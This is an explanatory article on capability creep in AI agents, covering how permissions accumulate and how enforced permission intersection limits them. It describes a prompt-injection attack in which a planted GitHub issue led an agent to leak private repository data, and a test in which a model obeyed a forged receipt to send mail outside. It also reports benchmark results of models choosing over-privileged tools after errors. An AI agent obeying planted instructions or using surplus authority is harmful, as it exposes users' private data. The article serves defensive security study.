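# Capability creep in AI agents: policy engines, capability diffs and human review compared with enforced permission intersection

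## What is capability creep in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using other software to do things like read files, query databases, send messages and edit code. Capability creep is the growth of an agent's authority beyond what its work needs. For example, a coding assistant might start with read access to one project and a year later be able to rewrite fifty, possibly without anyone having decided that it should have that access.

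Here, "capability" means an action the agent is permitted to take. AI researchers mostly use the word for a model's skill. In computer security it has an older technical meaning. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may access the object named on it.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, the program around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model writes a structured request to call a tool, the program carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes a system outside the model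 read, write, compute or transmit something. Under this definition, looking up a record needs authorisation just as deleting one does.

Many tools run on a separate program called a tool server. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

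The tool server usually needs a credential, such as a token or key, to act on a resource such as a code host, mailbox or cloud account. The resource checks the credential against its own access rules, then performs or refuses the operation. In GitHub's installation notes for its MCP server, for example, the user stores a personal access token in an environment variable and passes that variable to the server at start-up. The model can then use whatever access the token grants without needing to see the token.

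Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who wants something done, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The service receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but it ordinarily cannot determine whether the request follows from the user's instruction or from a sentence in a web page that the model read earlier.

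### Permissions, grants and effective authority

A permission is one operation allowed on one resource, such as writing to a named repository. A grant is a recorded decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, and a credential lets the agent exercise them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) separates these terms in much the same way. The distinction is useful because a single grant can confer a very large number of permissions. A standing permission stays in force between tasks until someone removes it.

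OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person authorise an application to act on their account without handing over a password. It expresses grants as scopes, which are named bundles of permissions attached to a token. On GitHub, for example, the "repo" scope covers operations on every repository the user can reach, and "read:org" covers reading an organisation's team membership.

Safety depends on the agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen at a given moment, through its own credentials or through tools that hold theirs. This can differ considerably from the authority anyone has documented. Parkinson and colleagues list factors that widen the gap, including tokens that tool servers retain and credentials left inside tools.

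The list of tools shown to a model can differ from what the agent has authority to do. GitHub's MCP server hides tools that a classic personal access token lacks the scopes for (GitHub, 2026). With the newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse calls the token does not cover, so the list can include tools the agent has no authority to use. The list can also omit actions the token permits. GitHub (2025) noted that a user who needs only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, would load 27 by enabling the two groups they belong to, and it introduced a setting that loads single tools instead. The setting shortens the list but does not reduce the token's permissions. If the same agent has a command line and can read the file where the user keeps the token, it could call GitHub directly, so its effective authority is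 that of the token.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual standard for judging whether authority exceeds what the work needs is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated this design principle as requiring every program and every user to operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. The principle doesn't specify how large a "job" is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) recounts that organisations settled for giving people the permissions of their role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. The paper argues that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, and software can work out a permission set when it assigns the work.

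Whether an agent has too much access depends on whether its permissions are judged against its role or its current task. Write access to fifty repositories may look reasonable for a "coding assistant", but it is far more than the agent needs to summarise one bug tracker.

Excess authority is dangerous partly because someone else may get to use it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. In UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write there, the check succeeds, and debugging text overwrites the billing records. A confused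 deputy is a program that holds authority from one source and uses it at the request of another party who lacks it.

An agent with broad credentials closely fits the description. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs alone, but the agent's permissions allow it.

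### Growth over months and accumulation within a run

Capability creep, when the term is unqualified, means the growth of an agent's standing permissions over weeks and months. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes it in widely used coding agents. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment whose policy file lists the commands and resources the agent may use. When the agent tries to go beyond those limits, the user gets a permission request. Permissions accumulate because users rarely revoke what they granted under a deadline. The paper calls this privilege creep, the older term from work on human accounts.

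The Australian Signals Directorate prefers the term "scope creep" and uses it loosely, including for permissions that were too broad from the outset, such as a calendar bot's access to everyone's meetings. Its main example is a hypothetical procurement agent that has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and whose permissions are reviewed only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the authority to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The procurement agent's own permissions were too broad from the start and never grew, although other agents came to depend on it more. Over-granting at the start and creep afterwards expose an organisation in the same way, but they call for different checks, because a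 careful review at deployment would catch the calendar bot's excess access but miss any permissions added six months later.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses "capability creep" to mean an attack on a much shorter timescale. Within one session, an agent accumulates access across successive tool calls beyond what any individual task requires, until a small initial privilege has become a large one.

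*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a closely related quantity, the authority that stays reachable after the last step that justified it. In its simplest example, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and then sends a message, and each of these three steps needs exactly one permission. The count increases by one for every permission that the agent could use at a step but does not need there.

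| Rule for access | Reachable at "read" | Reachable at "configure" | Reachable at "send" | Unneeded units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything at the start | read, configure, send | read, configure, send | read, configure, send | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Grant at first need, then keep | read | read, configure | read, configure, send | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Grant for one step, then withdraw | read | configure | send | 0 |

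Granting every permission at the start gives the agent three units of access before it needs them and three after it has stopped needing them. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it removes the three early units but leaves the three late ones, which are capability creep in the strict sense. All three rules permit every action the task requires, so a log of allowed and refused calls would be the same under each.

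Yu and colleagues also ran a small live test in which Qwen2 7B, a modest open model, handled a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent its one approved message, it received a forged delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where the permission expired at the end of its step. The test gives a concrete example of how a leftover permission can be misused, but it covers only one workflow and one model. The expiring permissions also relied on the experimenters' own list of what each step needed, which a real deployment would not have.

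Creep can happen within a single run without happening across runs, and vice versa. An agent whose credentials all expire at the end of each run has no standing permissions, but it may still gather far too many during the run. An agent that gives up each permission promptly can still creep over time if its owner keeps widening what it may request.

Both kinds of accumulation differ from an increase in the model's skill. An agent's authority covers everything the surrounding systems would allow it to do, whether or not the model would try it, so replacing the model with a more skilful one doesn't change that authority. A more skilful model may, however, do more good or harm with the same authority.

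Capability creep also differs from classical privilege escalation, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw to get past a check. In capability creep, every check works as designed and the agent holds valid permission for each call, so there is no flaw for a software patch to fix. Chu makes this point about accumulation within a session, where permitted calls can also combine into a result nobody authorised, but it applies equally to growth over months.

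### A coding assistant with a classic token

Parkinson and colleagues describe an ordinary setup in which a coding assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, and the user authenticates with a classic personal access token carrying the "repo" scope. By their count, the August 2026 release of the server gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and the agent can use them in every repository the user can access. The user in their example has 50 repositories: one public project the user maintains, another public project the user contributes to, and 48 private ones.

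If every tool applies to every repository, there are 40 × 50 = 2,000 tool-repository pairs, of which 16 × 50 = 800 can change something. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the task needs two read-only tools on that repository, or 2 of the 2,000 pairs. The total is a rough upper estimate, since some tools do not act on a single repository and a contributor to someone else's project may lack the right to do everything there. Even if the true number were half as large, the task would need 0.2% of the pairs.

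Other people can exploit an agent's surplus access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A fine-grained token with read access to only the public repository would have stopped it.

But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. If the user widens the fine-grained token each time and never narrows it, the agent drifts back toward the 2,000 pairs, even though each grant looks sensible. With the classic token, the agent's effective authority can grow without a new grant. When the user gains access to a fifty-first repository, the agent gains another 40 pairs without anyone approving them.

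### Computed limits and human judgement

One way to contain this growth is to compute a limit each time the agent acts. Under permission intersection, an agent may do only what the user, the agent's grants, the current task and the organisation's ceiling all allow. The ceiling is a limit set outside the agent's own grants, and no new grant can exceed it. If the task is to summarise one repository's issues, and the system has a correct record of that task, the assistant can use only 2 pairs while the task lasts, however many its token has accumulated.

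The other way is to have people judge changes to what the agent may do. They maintain the rules for a policy engine, which is software outside the model that allows or denies each requested action. They read capability diffs, which compare two sets of permissions, such as those before and after a change, and they approve or reject requests for more permissions. A policy engine can also compute an intersection, so the two ways differ in whether the limit follows automatically from the user and the task or depends on someone having kept the rules up to date. Requiring a person's judgement before access is also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a rule a "prescript" and hoped it would discourage abuse by making someone consider whether the access was needed.

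## Why do agents' permissions grow and rarely shrink?

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, the tool returns an error, the task stops, and the person waiting for the result has an immediate reason to widen the grant. An unneeded permission causes no error. Parkinson and colleagues say this is why excess permissions persist, since their holders never use most of them.

Removing a permission, unlike adding one, may also break a job that runs only once a quarter. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security vendor Illumio, says organisations don't want to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the same pattern appears in open-source software. In *Set up permissions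 for Github workflows*, Joyce (2023), writing to a project on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, proposed that its automated jobs should have read-only access unless a particular job needed to write. The project welcomed the change but had not made it until an outsider suggested it.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose an agent starts with no permissions, gains *a* permissions each month, and loses each one it holds at a monthly rate *m*. The number held, N, then changes at the rate a − mN, and after t months it is

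N(t) = (a/m)(1 − e^(−mt)).

A permission lasts 1/m months on average, and the total levels off at a/m. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any deployment. In both rows, the agent gains 4 permissions a month.

| Removal rate | Average life of a permission | Held after 6 months | After 12 | After 24 | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.02 | 50 months | 23 | 43 | 76 | 200 |
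| m = 0.5 | 2 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

After the first month, the two agents hold about 4 and 3 permissions, so an early review would find little difference between them. Stricter approval of new permissions helps less than expiry does. If reviewers rejected half of the additions in the first row, the agent would still hold 38 permissions after two years, and the total would be rising toward 100. Expiry keeps the total at 8 even if reviewers reject nothing.

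An agent that starts with N₀ permissions still holds N₀e^(−mt) of them after t months. If a prototype starts with 100 permissions and m is 0.02, it still holds 62 of them after two years, in addition to the 76 in the table.

The model gives every permission equal weight, although deleting a repository matters more than reading an issue. It also counts every permission the agent holds, not just the excess, so if the work needs all 76 permissions that the first agent holds after two years, there has been no creep by then. It treats additions as independent of removals, but an agent that loses a permission it still needs will request it again, so faster expiry leads to more requests. Finally, it assumes that permissions arrive at a steady pace, but a single grant can add dozens at once.

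### Broad credentials that outlive the prototype

Developers often give a prototype wide access because nobody yet knows what it will need, and they usually don't narrow it later. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT reseller SHI, says people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to restrict them.

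The best-documented case comes from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing and publishing code. Most of these jobs involve no language model, but they act on repositories through tokens, as agents do. GitHub issues a new token for each job and cancels it when the job ends, but the setting that controls the token's permissions stays in place, so each new job gets the same permissions as the last.

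When GitHub (2021) introduced finer control over the token in April 2021, it left that setting's default at read and write access to everything. GitHub (2023) changed the default to read-only in February, calling the old one too permissive, but only for new enterprises, organisations and repositories. Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository inside an older organisation inherits that organisation's setting, so it can still start with the old default. In a post that June, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that a significant number of workflows, the files that define these jobs, still ran with full write access they did not need.

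The most quoted measurement of the problem comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which found that only 900 of 447,238 GitHub workflow files used the field that sets permissions. The files came from 213,854 repositories, which the researchers found by searching a public archive of GitHub events from 2019 to July 2021 for repositories where the automation account had been active. The other 99.8% of files did not use the field, though Parkinson and colleagues cite that figure as the share of workflows that were over-privileged.

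The figure therefore shows how rarely people change a default. It does not compare what the workflows were allowed to do with what they did. The field was also only about three months old when the archive search period ended. Because the researchers chose repositories where automation had left traces, some of the workflows presumably needed write access.

Later work gives lower figures and uses different definitions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared no permissions. It treats all of these as having full write access, but since 2023 that has been true only where the old default remains. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) looked at what each step of a job needs and judged 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories over-privileged. This is the strongest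 evidence of the three because it is based on what jobs need rather than on whether permissions were declared.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of cloud accounts in general, in which identities used just 1% of the permissions they had been granted. But Microsoft reported the figure in a post announcing its own access-management features, and a permission can be necessary even if it hasn't been used recently.

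None of these measurements tracks the same agent or workflow over time. They show a large surplus of permissions at one moment, and most of the GitHub surplus was there from the first day. They are stronger evidence that permissions rarely shrink than that they grow.

### Approvals that the software remembers

Coding agents prompt the user before running a command that no rule covers, and most people soon tire of answering the same prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore lets them save the answer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent needs approval to run a project's tests with `npm test`. The user can approve the command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the second option covers every command that begins with `npm test`. Claude Code saves the rule in a file in the repository and applies it to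 all later sessions there.

A quick approval of one command thus becomes a standing permission for many similar commands. What the rule allows can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and an agent that can edit the project can edit that script.

Anthropic has limited the growth of permissions in Claude Code in several ways. Approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so some prompts offer only one-time approval. If the user approves several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. The user can list and delete saved rules in a dialog, but has to think of opening it and has no reason to while the rules are working.

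Rules that people write by hand tend to widen because people want fewer interruptions. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates of more than 80 narrow rules for Claude Code, each allowing one kind of command. The permission prompts continued because the agent often chained commands together and, by the developer's account, Claude Code checked each chain as a whole. After a week of trying different ways to write the rules, the developer concluded that narrow rules don't work with chained commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code splits the chain and checks each part, so this complaint may no longer apply. But when narrow rules fail to stop the prompts, the quickest remedy is still one broad rule, and a rule that names only the command-line tool allows every command.

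A remembered approval can also bypass a check that a developer built deliberately. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software can supply a function that decides whether to allow a tool call. According to Anthropic, the software approves calls to any tool on the developer's allowed list without running that function, with a few exceptions. A developer who adds a tool to the list for convenience may therefore exempt most calls to that tool from the check.

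### Grants that cover whatever a tool server adds

Some grants cover a source of tools instead of individual tools. In Claude Code, the rule `mcp__puppeteer__*` allows every tool from a server called "puppeteer", which controls a web browser. If the server's next release adds a tool, the rule already covers it and the user sees no prompt. The agent's effective authority can grow this way even if the credential behind the server stays the same, because the new tool lets the agent do something the credential always permitted.

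A narrower pattern such as `mcp__github__get_*` covers only GitHub tools whose names start with "get_", so it would not cover a new tool for deleting files. This works only if the server's developers name their tools accurately and existing tools keep doing what they did when the user approved them.

An attack in March 2025 showed what can happen when permissions stay in place after the code that uses them changes. Thousands of GitHub workflows used tj-actions/changed-files, a third-party component that lists the files a proposed change touches. Most workflows refer to such components by a version label, which whoever controls the component can point at different code. Moazen and colleagues recount that an attacker did this, and the substituted code printed passwords and keys from the workflows' memory into their logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. Their owners had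 not granted anything new, and the substituted code ran with the access they had already given to the original.

Users can guard against this by referring to a component by a fingerprint of its exact code, but Koishybayev and colleagues found that only about 1% of references to third-party components used one. Users who do this also stop receiving security fixes automatically.

### Agents that serve several people

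An agent shared by a department has to handle everyone's requests, so its owner tends to give it every permission that any of its users needs. Suppose each user needs 10 permissions, of which 4 are common to everyone and 6 are unique to that user. An agent for 20 users then needs 4 + (20 × 6) = 124 permissions. Any one request needs at most 10 of them, so at least 114 are surplus.

The union grows with each new user and does not shrink by itself when one leaves. To reduce it, someone would have to work out which permissions only that user needed, and the agent's list of grants does not record this.

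A contributed article by Wing Security, a vendor, in The Hacker News gives the example of a company of about 1,000 people that sets up an agent for its marketing team and gives it broad access to customer data so that it can serve several roles. A new employee whose access is deliberately narrow asks the agent why customers are leaving. The agent replies with details about specific customers that the employee could not have looked up. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and the employee may not realise anything has gone wrong. The logs show that the agent read the data, not the employee, which makes the agent's excess permissions harder to notice and so less likely to be removed.

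### Sub-agents that inherit everything

Agents can also hand part of a task to another agent. The simplest way to set this up is to let the sub-agent use the same credentials, which gives it all of the first agent's authority even though it does only part of the work. If the coding assistant with 2,000 tool-repository pairs shares its credentials with a sub-agent that summarises issues, the sub-agent also holds all 2,000 pairs but needs only 2.

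GitHub Actions sets permissions for each job as a whole, and Moazen and colleagues measured the result. In their main example, a job checks the formatting of documents in three steps. The first reads the code, the second lists the changed files, and the third posts comments on the proposed change. Only the third needs write access, but all three can post comments or approve the change, even though the job's owner had followed GitHub's advice and declared only the permissions the job needed to run.

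Moazen and colleagues then built a system that gives each step only the permissions it needs. They tested it on 42 jobs chosen because they were over-privileged, and it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. Because of how the jobs were chosen, the figure does not describe workflows in general, but it shows how much of the excess permissions in such jobs comes from inheritance.

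### How models use surplus authority

Unused permissions do no harm until someone exploits them or the agent starts to use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily agents choose tools more powerful than a task needs. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a powerful one writes directly to the employee database.

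The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as maintenance downtime, and a second call succeeds. The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

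*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on eight models, and some of the rates changed considerably. DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%, so two of the original six dropped below the 30% line. Differences in how the two teams ran the models may explain the changes. The finding that many models over-reach has held up better than the exact count of models above 30%.

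The rerun also shows that most of the over-reaching is a reaction to failure. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks. With the temporary errors, its over-privileged rate was 56.6%.

The benchmark's main measure understates the behaviour because it excludes agents that try each ordinary tool once and then turn to a powerful one, even though retrying would have worked. Including those runs raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18.0% to 87.3%. A low rate can also result from an agent giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

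Telling the model to prefer the least powerful tool and labelling each tool with its privilege level helped but did not solve the problem. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. All of these tests took place in simulation, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

ToolPrivBench measures choices among tools the agent already has, so it does not show permissions growing. It does suggest two ways a model's habits could contribute to creep. If the agent had to ask before using the powerful tool, a brief outage would lead it to request more access, and if that approval were saved, it would remain in place after the outage ended. And once an agent has used a surplus permission, a later review of its activity may conclude that the agent needs it.

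### Is this different from employees' access?

Employees accumulate access too. Someone given access to files for a temporary project may still have it years later. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data-access vendor Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents pose a different problem. He says an employee's access grows gradually, in ways that security teams know how to recognise, whereas an agent may act for several employees with different permissions, create another agent to do part of the work, or complete a task in a way nobody foresaw when granting the access. Nandakumara takes the opposite view, saying that without the AI, this is "the familiar problem of a new identity with broad credentials and no role".

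Nandakumara has the better case about why permissions grow. Old defaults, forgotten project access and the fear of breaking something affect both people and agents. GitHub's workflows accumulated the same excess permissions, including those that pass from a job to its steps, though most of these workflows contain no language model. Shared accounts with the combined access of many users also predate AI agents.

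Scott's argument is stronger on what happens after an agent accumulates excess permissions. Most employees never use access they have forgotten about, but an agent may start using it after a single error message or an instruction planted in a document. It can also pass its authority to a sub-agent mid-task, long before any quarterly review. The same amount of permission creep is therefore likely to be more dangerous in an agent than in an employee.

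Employees and agents also differ in what prompts an organisation to remove their access. When an employee changes jobs or resigns, the organisation has a reason to withdraw permissions, though it often misses some. An agent has no leaving date unless its owner sets one. But an agent's work, unlike an employee's continuous work, usually comes as separate tasks, so its owner has an opportunity to withdraw access when each one ends.

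## What does it mean to enforce permission intersection?

To enforce permission intersection, a system refuses any pair of operation and resource that lies outside the set

E = U ∩ A ∩ M ∩ C,

where the symbol ∩ keeps only the pairs that appear in both of the sets it joins.

| Set | What it contains | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| U | What the user may do now | Whoever administers the user's access |
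| A | What the agent's grants allow | The agent's owner |
| M | What the task's mandate allows | Whoever defines or starts the task |
| C | What the organisation's ceiling allows | The organisation's security staff |

A mandate records what a person has delegated for a particular purpose, within what limits and until when. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within organisational policy. It also treats reading a document and transmitting it as separate permissions, so an agent allowed to read a document still needs authority to transmit it.

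### Why growth in the agent's grants cannot widen the other limits

The proof is short. Take any permission x in E. By the definition of intersection, x belongs to U, A, M and C. Every member of E therefore belongs to each of the four sets:

E ⊆ U, E ⊆ A, E ⊆ M and E ⊆ C.

Now suppose capability creep enlarges the agent's grants from A to A′ while the other sets stay the same. The new result is

E′ = U ∩ A′ ∩ M ∩ C ⊆ U ∩ M ∩ C.

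The right-hand side doesn't contain A′, so the limit is the same however many permissions the agent has gained. E can never have more members than the smallest of the four sets, so if the mandate allows two pairs, the agent can use at most two.

E can still grow within this limit. If the user holds a permission, the task calls for it and the organisation allows it, adding it to A also adds it to E. This is usually what the person adding it wanted.

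The proof does not rule out creep when all four sets grow. If each set gains permissions and loses none, E keeps every permission it had and may gain more. *Policy evaluation logic*, documentation from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, notes the same effect with two sets, where removing a ceiling from a user may increase what the user can do. A permission that all four sets exclude enters E only after four separate changes, but one that three sets already allow needs just one. If an organisation's users have wide access, its mandates allow "any coding work" and it has no real ceiling, it is relying on A alone, and A is the set that tends to creep.

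E also describes only what the rule allows. It equals the agent's effective authority only if every route to a resource passes through an enforcement point, the component that intercepts an action and carries it out only if the rule permits it. Parkinson and colleagues assume this in their design and call it the most demanding of the four assumptions their guarantees depend on.

### Running as the user, or through a shared account

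Many agents use only one of the four sets. An agent that receives the user's credential runs as the user, so E = U. It can't exceed the user's rights, but it can use all of them for any task, and it gains any new rights the user is given.

An agent can instead use a shared service account, an identity that belongs to a program and stays the same whoever makes the request. Then E = A, and the agent can do things for users that they couldn't do themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for its administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy, because it uses a permission that is in A but not in U.

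If the system knows which user made the request, intersection removes every agent permission that the user lacks, because the effective permissions E are a subset of the user's permissions U (E ⊆ U). Intersecting only the agent's and the user's permissions would still leave some that are irrelevant to the task, which the mandate removes.

### From 2,000 pairs to 2

In the earlier example, a coding assistant holds a classic GitHub token, and its user asks for a summary of the open issues in one public repository. This version adds an invented ceiling set by the organisation, which bars agents from writing to private repositories. The larger counts are again rough upper estimates.

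| Sets applied | Calculation | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| U | 40 tools × 50 repositories | 2,000 |
| U ∩ A | The classic token covers everything the user can do | 2,000 |
| U ∩ A ∩ C | 2,000 − (16 writing tools × 48 private repositories) | 1,232 |
| U ∩ A ∩ C ∩ M | Two read-only tools on one repository | 2 |

When the user gains a fifty-first repository, U and A both rise to 2,040 pairs, but E stays at 2. The next task, fixing a failing build, gets a new mandate that allows writing to that build's repository, and the old mandate ends.

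Almost all of the reduction comes from M. If the system recorded the task as "help with my repositories", M would exclude nothing, and the agent would have 1,232 pairs for a job that needs 2.

### The case of the disclosed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original report of the attack on private repositories mentioned earlier, which the company's researchers demonstrated on repositories they had set up. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. The user then asked the agent, which was running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues, an ordinary request. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The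 information included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move abroad and the user's salary.

Neither the tool server nor GitHub's access checks malfunctioned. Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural and says that GitHub could not fix it by patching the server. The private repositories were in U because the user owned them, and in A because the token covered them. A ceiling could have excluded them only by barring the agent from all private code, which would make a coding assistant much less useful. The mandate would have excluded them, because the task was to look at the issues in one public repository. It would have stopped the attack at the first private read, and it would also have refused the proposed change, since looking at issues requires no write access.

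Claude Desktop, the program the researchers used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and offers a rule for its own commercial product that confines each session to one repository. The rule works as a rough mandate, since an agent that starts with the public repository can't move to a private one. However, the rule also blocks any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

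In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced scanning for secrets, such as keys and passwords, in its server's tool calls. It warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data and advised users to choose tokens with the least privilege. A salary and a plan to move abroad are not secrets in this sense, so the scan would probably have let both through.

### When the system computes the overlap

The four sets can change while an agent is working, so the protection depends on when the system computes E. Suppose an agent starts a two-hour task at 9:00 with a token that lasts one hour. At 9:20 the user leaves a project and loses access to its repository. At 9:30 the agent tries to read that repository.

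| When the system computes E | Result at 9:30 | When the user's loss of access takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at dispatch (the start of the task) | Allowed | 11:00, when the task ends |
| Whenever it issues a token | Allowed | 10:00, when the agent needs a new token |
| At each call | Refused | 9:20, or when the system's record of the user's rights catches up |

Computing E when issuing a token is often easiest, because existing services already support tokens with built-in limits. According to Parkinson and colleagues, GitHub can issue an application a token that expires after one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. But Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change.

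Ibrahim and Li propose storing delegations as relationships in a live database and checking them at each request. An agent may view a folder only if it has a delegation from a user who can view the folder and an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent opens a session in the engineering department. It can read the engineering folder until the hour runs out or someone removes the session. Either event empties the intersection, so the next check fails without anyone finding and cancelling a token.

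Surapani and colleagues also favour deciding at each call. They trace the idea to complete mediation, the established security principle that a system should check every access attempt.

Checking permissions at each call still leaves gaps. Parkinson and colleagues note that a revocation takes time to spread, services may keep copies of tokens, and a request already under way will finish. If the agent read the repository at 9:19, the repository's contents remain in the model's context after the user loses access. The check also does nothing between calls, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in long chains of agents, a change of permission must interrupt the agents themselves. It describes a failure it calls orphaned instances, in which agents keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

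The situation can also become unsafe while the four sets stay the same. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) consider a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. An attacker takes over A, but C still holds a valid credential and its request is within its limits. Khan and Syed separate D, the most that C could ever do under that chain of delegation, from E(t), what C may do at time t, and require E(t) ⊆ D. When a trusted monitor reports that A is compromised, E(t) can shrink while D stays the same. If the system lacks up-to-date information about an agent that the decision depends on, it refuses the request. The design relies on something else to detect the compromise, and Khan and Syed support it with worked examples but have not tested it in a running system.

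If the user gains access midway, an overlap computed at dispatch will leave it out, and the agent may fail at something the user could now do. This is inconvenient but doesn't give the agent excess authority. Checking at each call would let the agent use the new access, but only if A, M and C allowed it too.

### Carrying two identities in one token

A service can't compute U ∩ A unless it knows both who the user is and which agent is acting. The usual way to convey both is token exchange, an extension of OAuth that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out in *RFC 8693* in 2020. An exchange on behalf of an agent goes as follows:

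1. The software that runs the agent obtains a token identifying the user.
2. It sends this to an authorisation server as the "subject token", together with the agent's own token as the "actor token". It can also name the service it wants to reach and the scopes it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy. The user's token may include a "may_act" field naming the agent as a party that may act for the user.
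4. The server issues a new token. Its "sub" field names the user, and its "act" field names the agent as the current actor.
5. The agent's software presents the new token to the service, which can now take both identities into account.

RFC 8693 calls this delegation. If the software sends no actor token, the result is impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. That is the E = U arrangement, unless the server narrows the new token's scopes.

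The standard defines the request and the reply, but each server's policy determines which permissions the token grants. A server can issue a token for the intersection, or one that covers everything the user may do. The scopes in a request apply to every service the request names. If an agent needs to read from one service and write to another, a single token with both scopes lets it read from and write to both, while two separate tokens give it only the access it needs.

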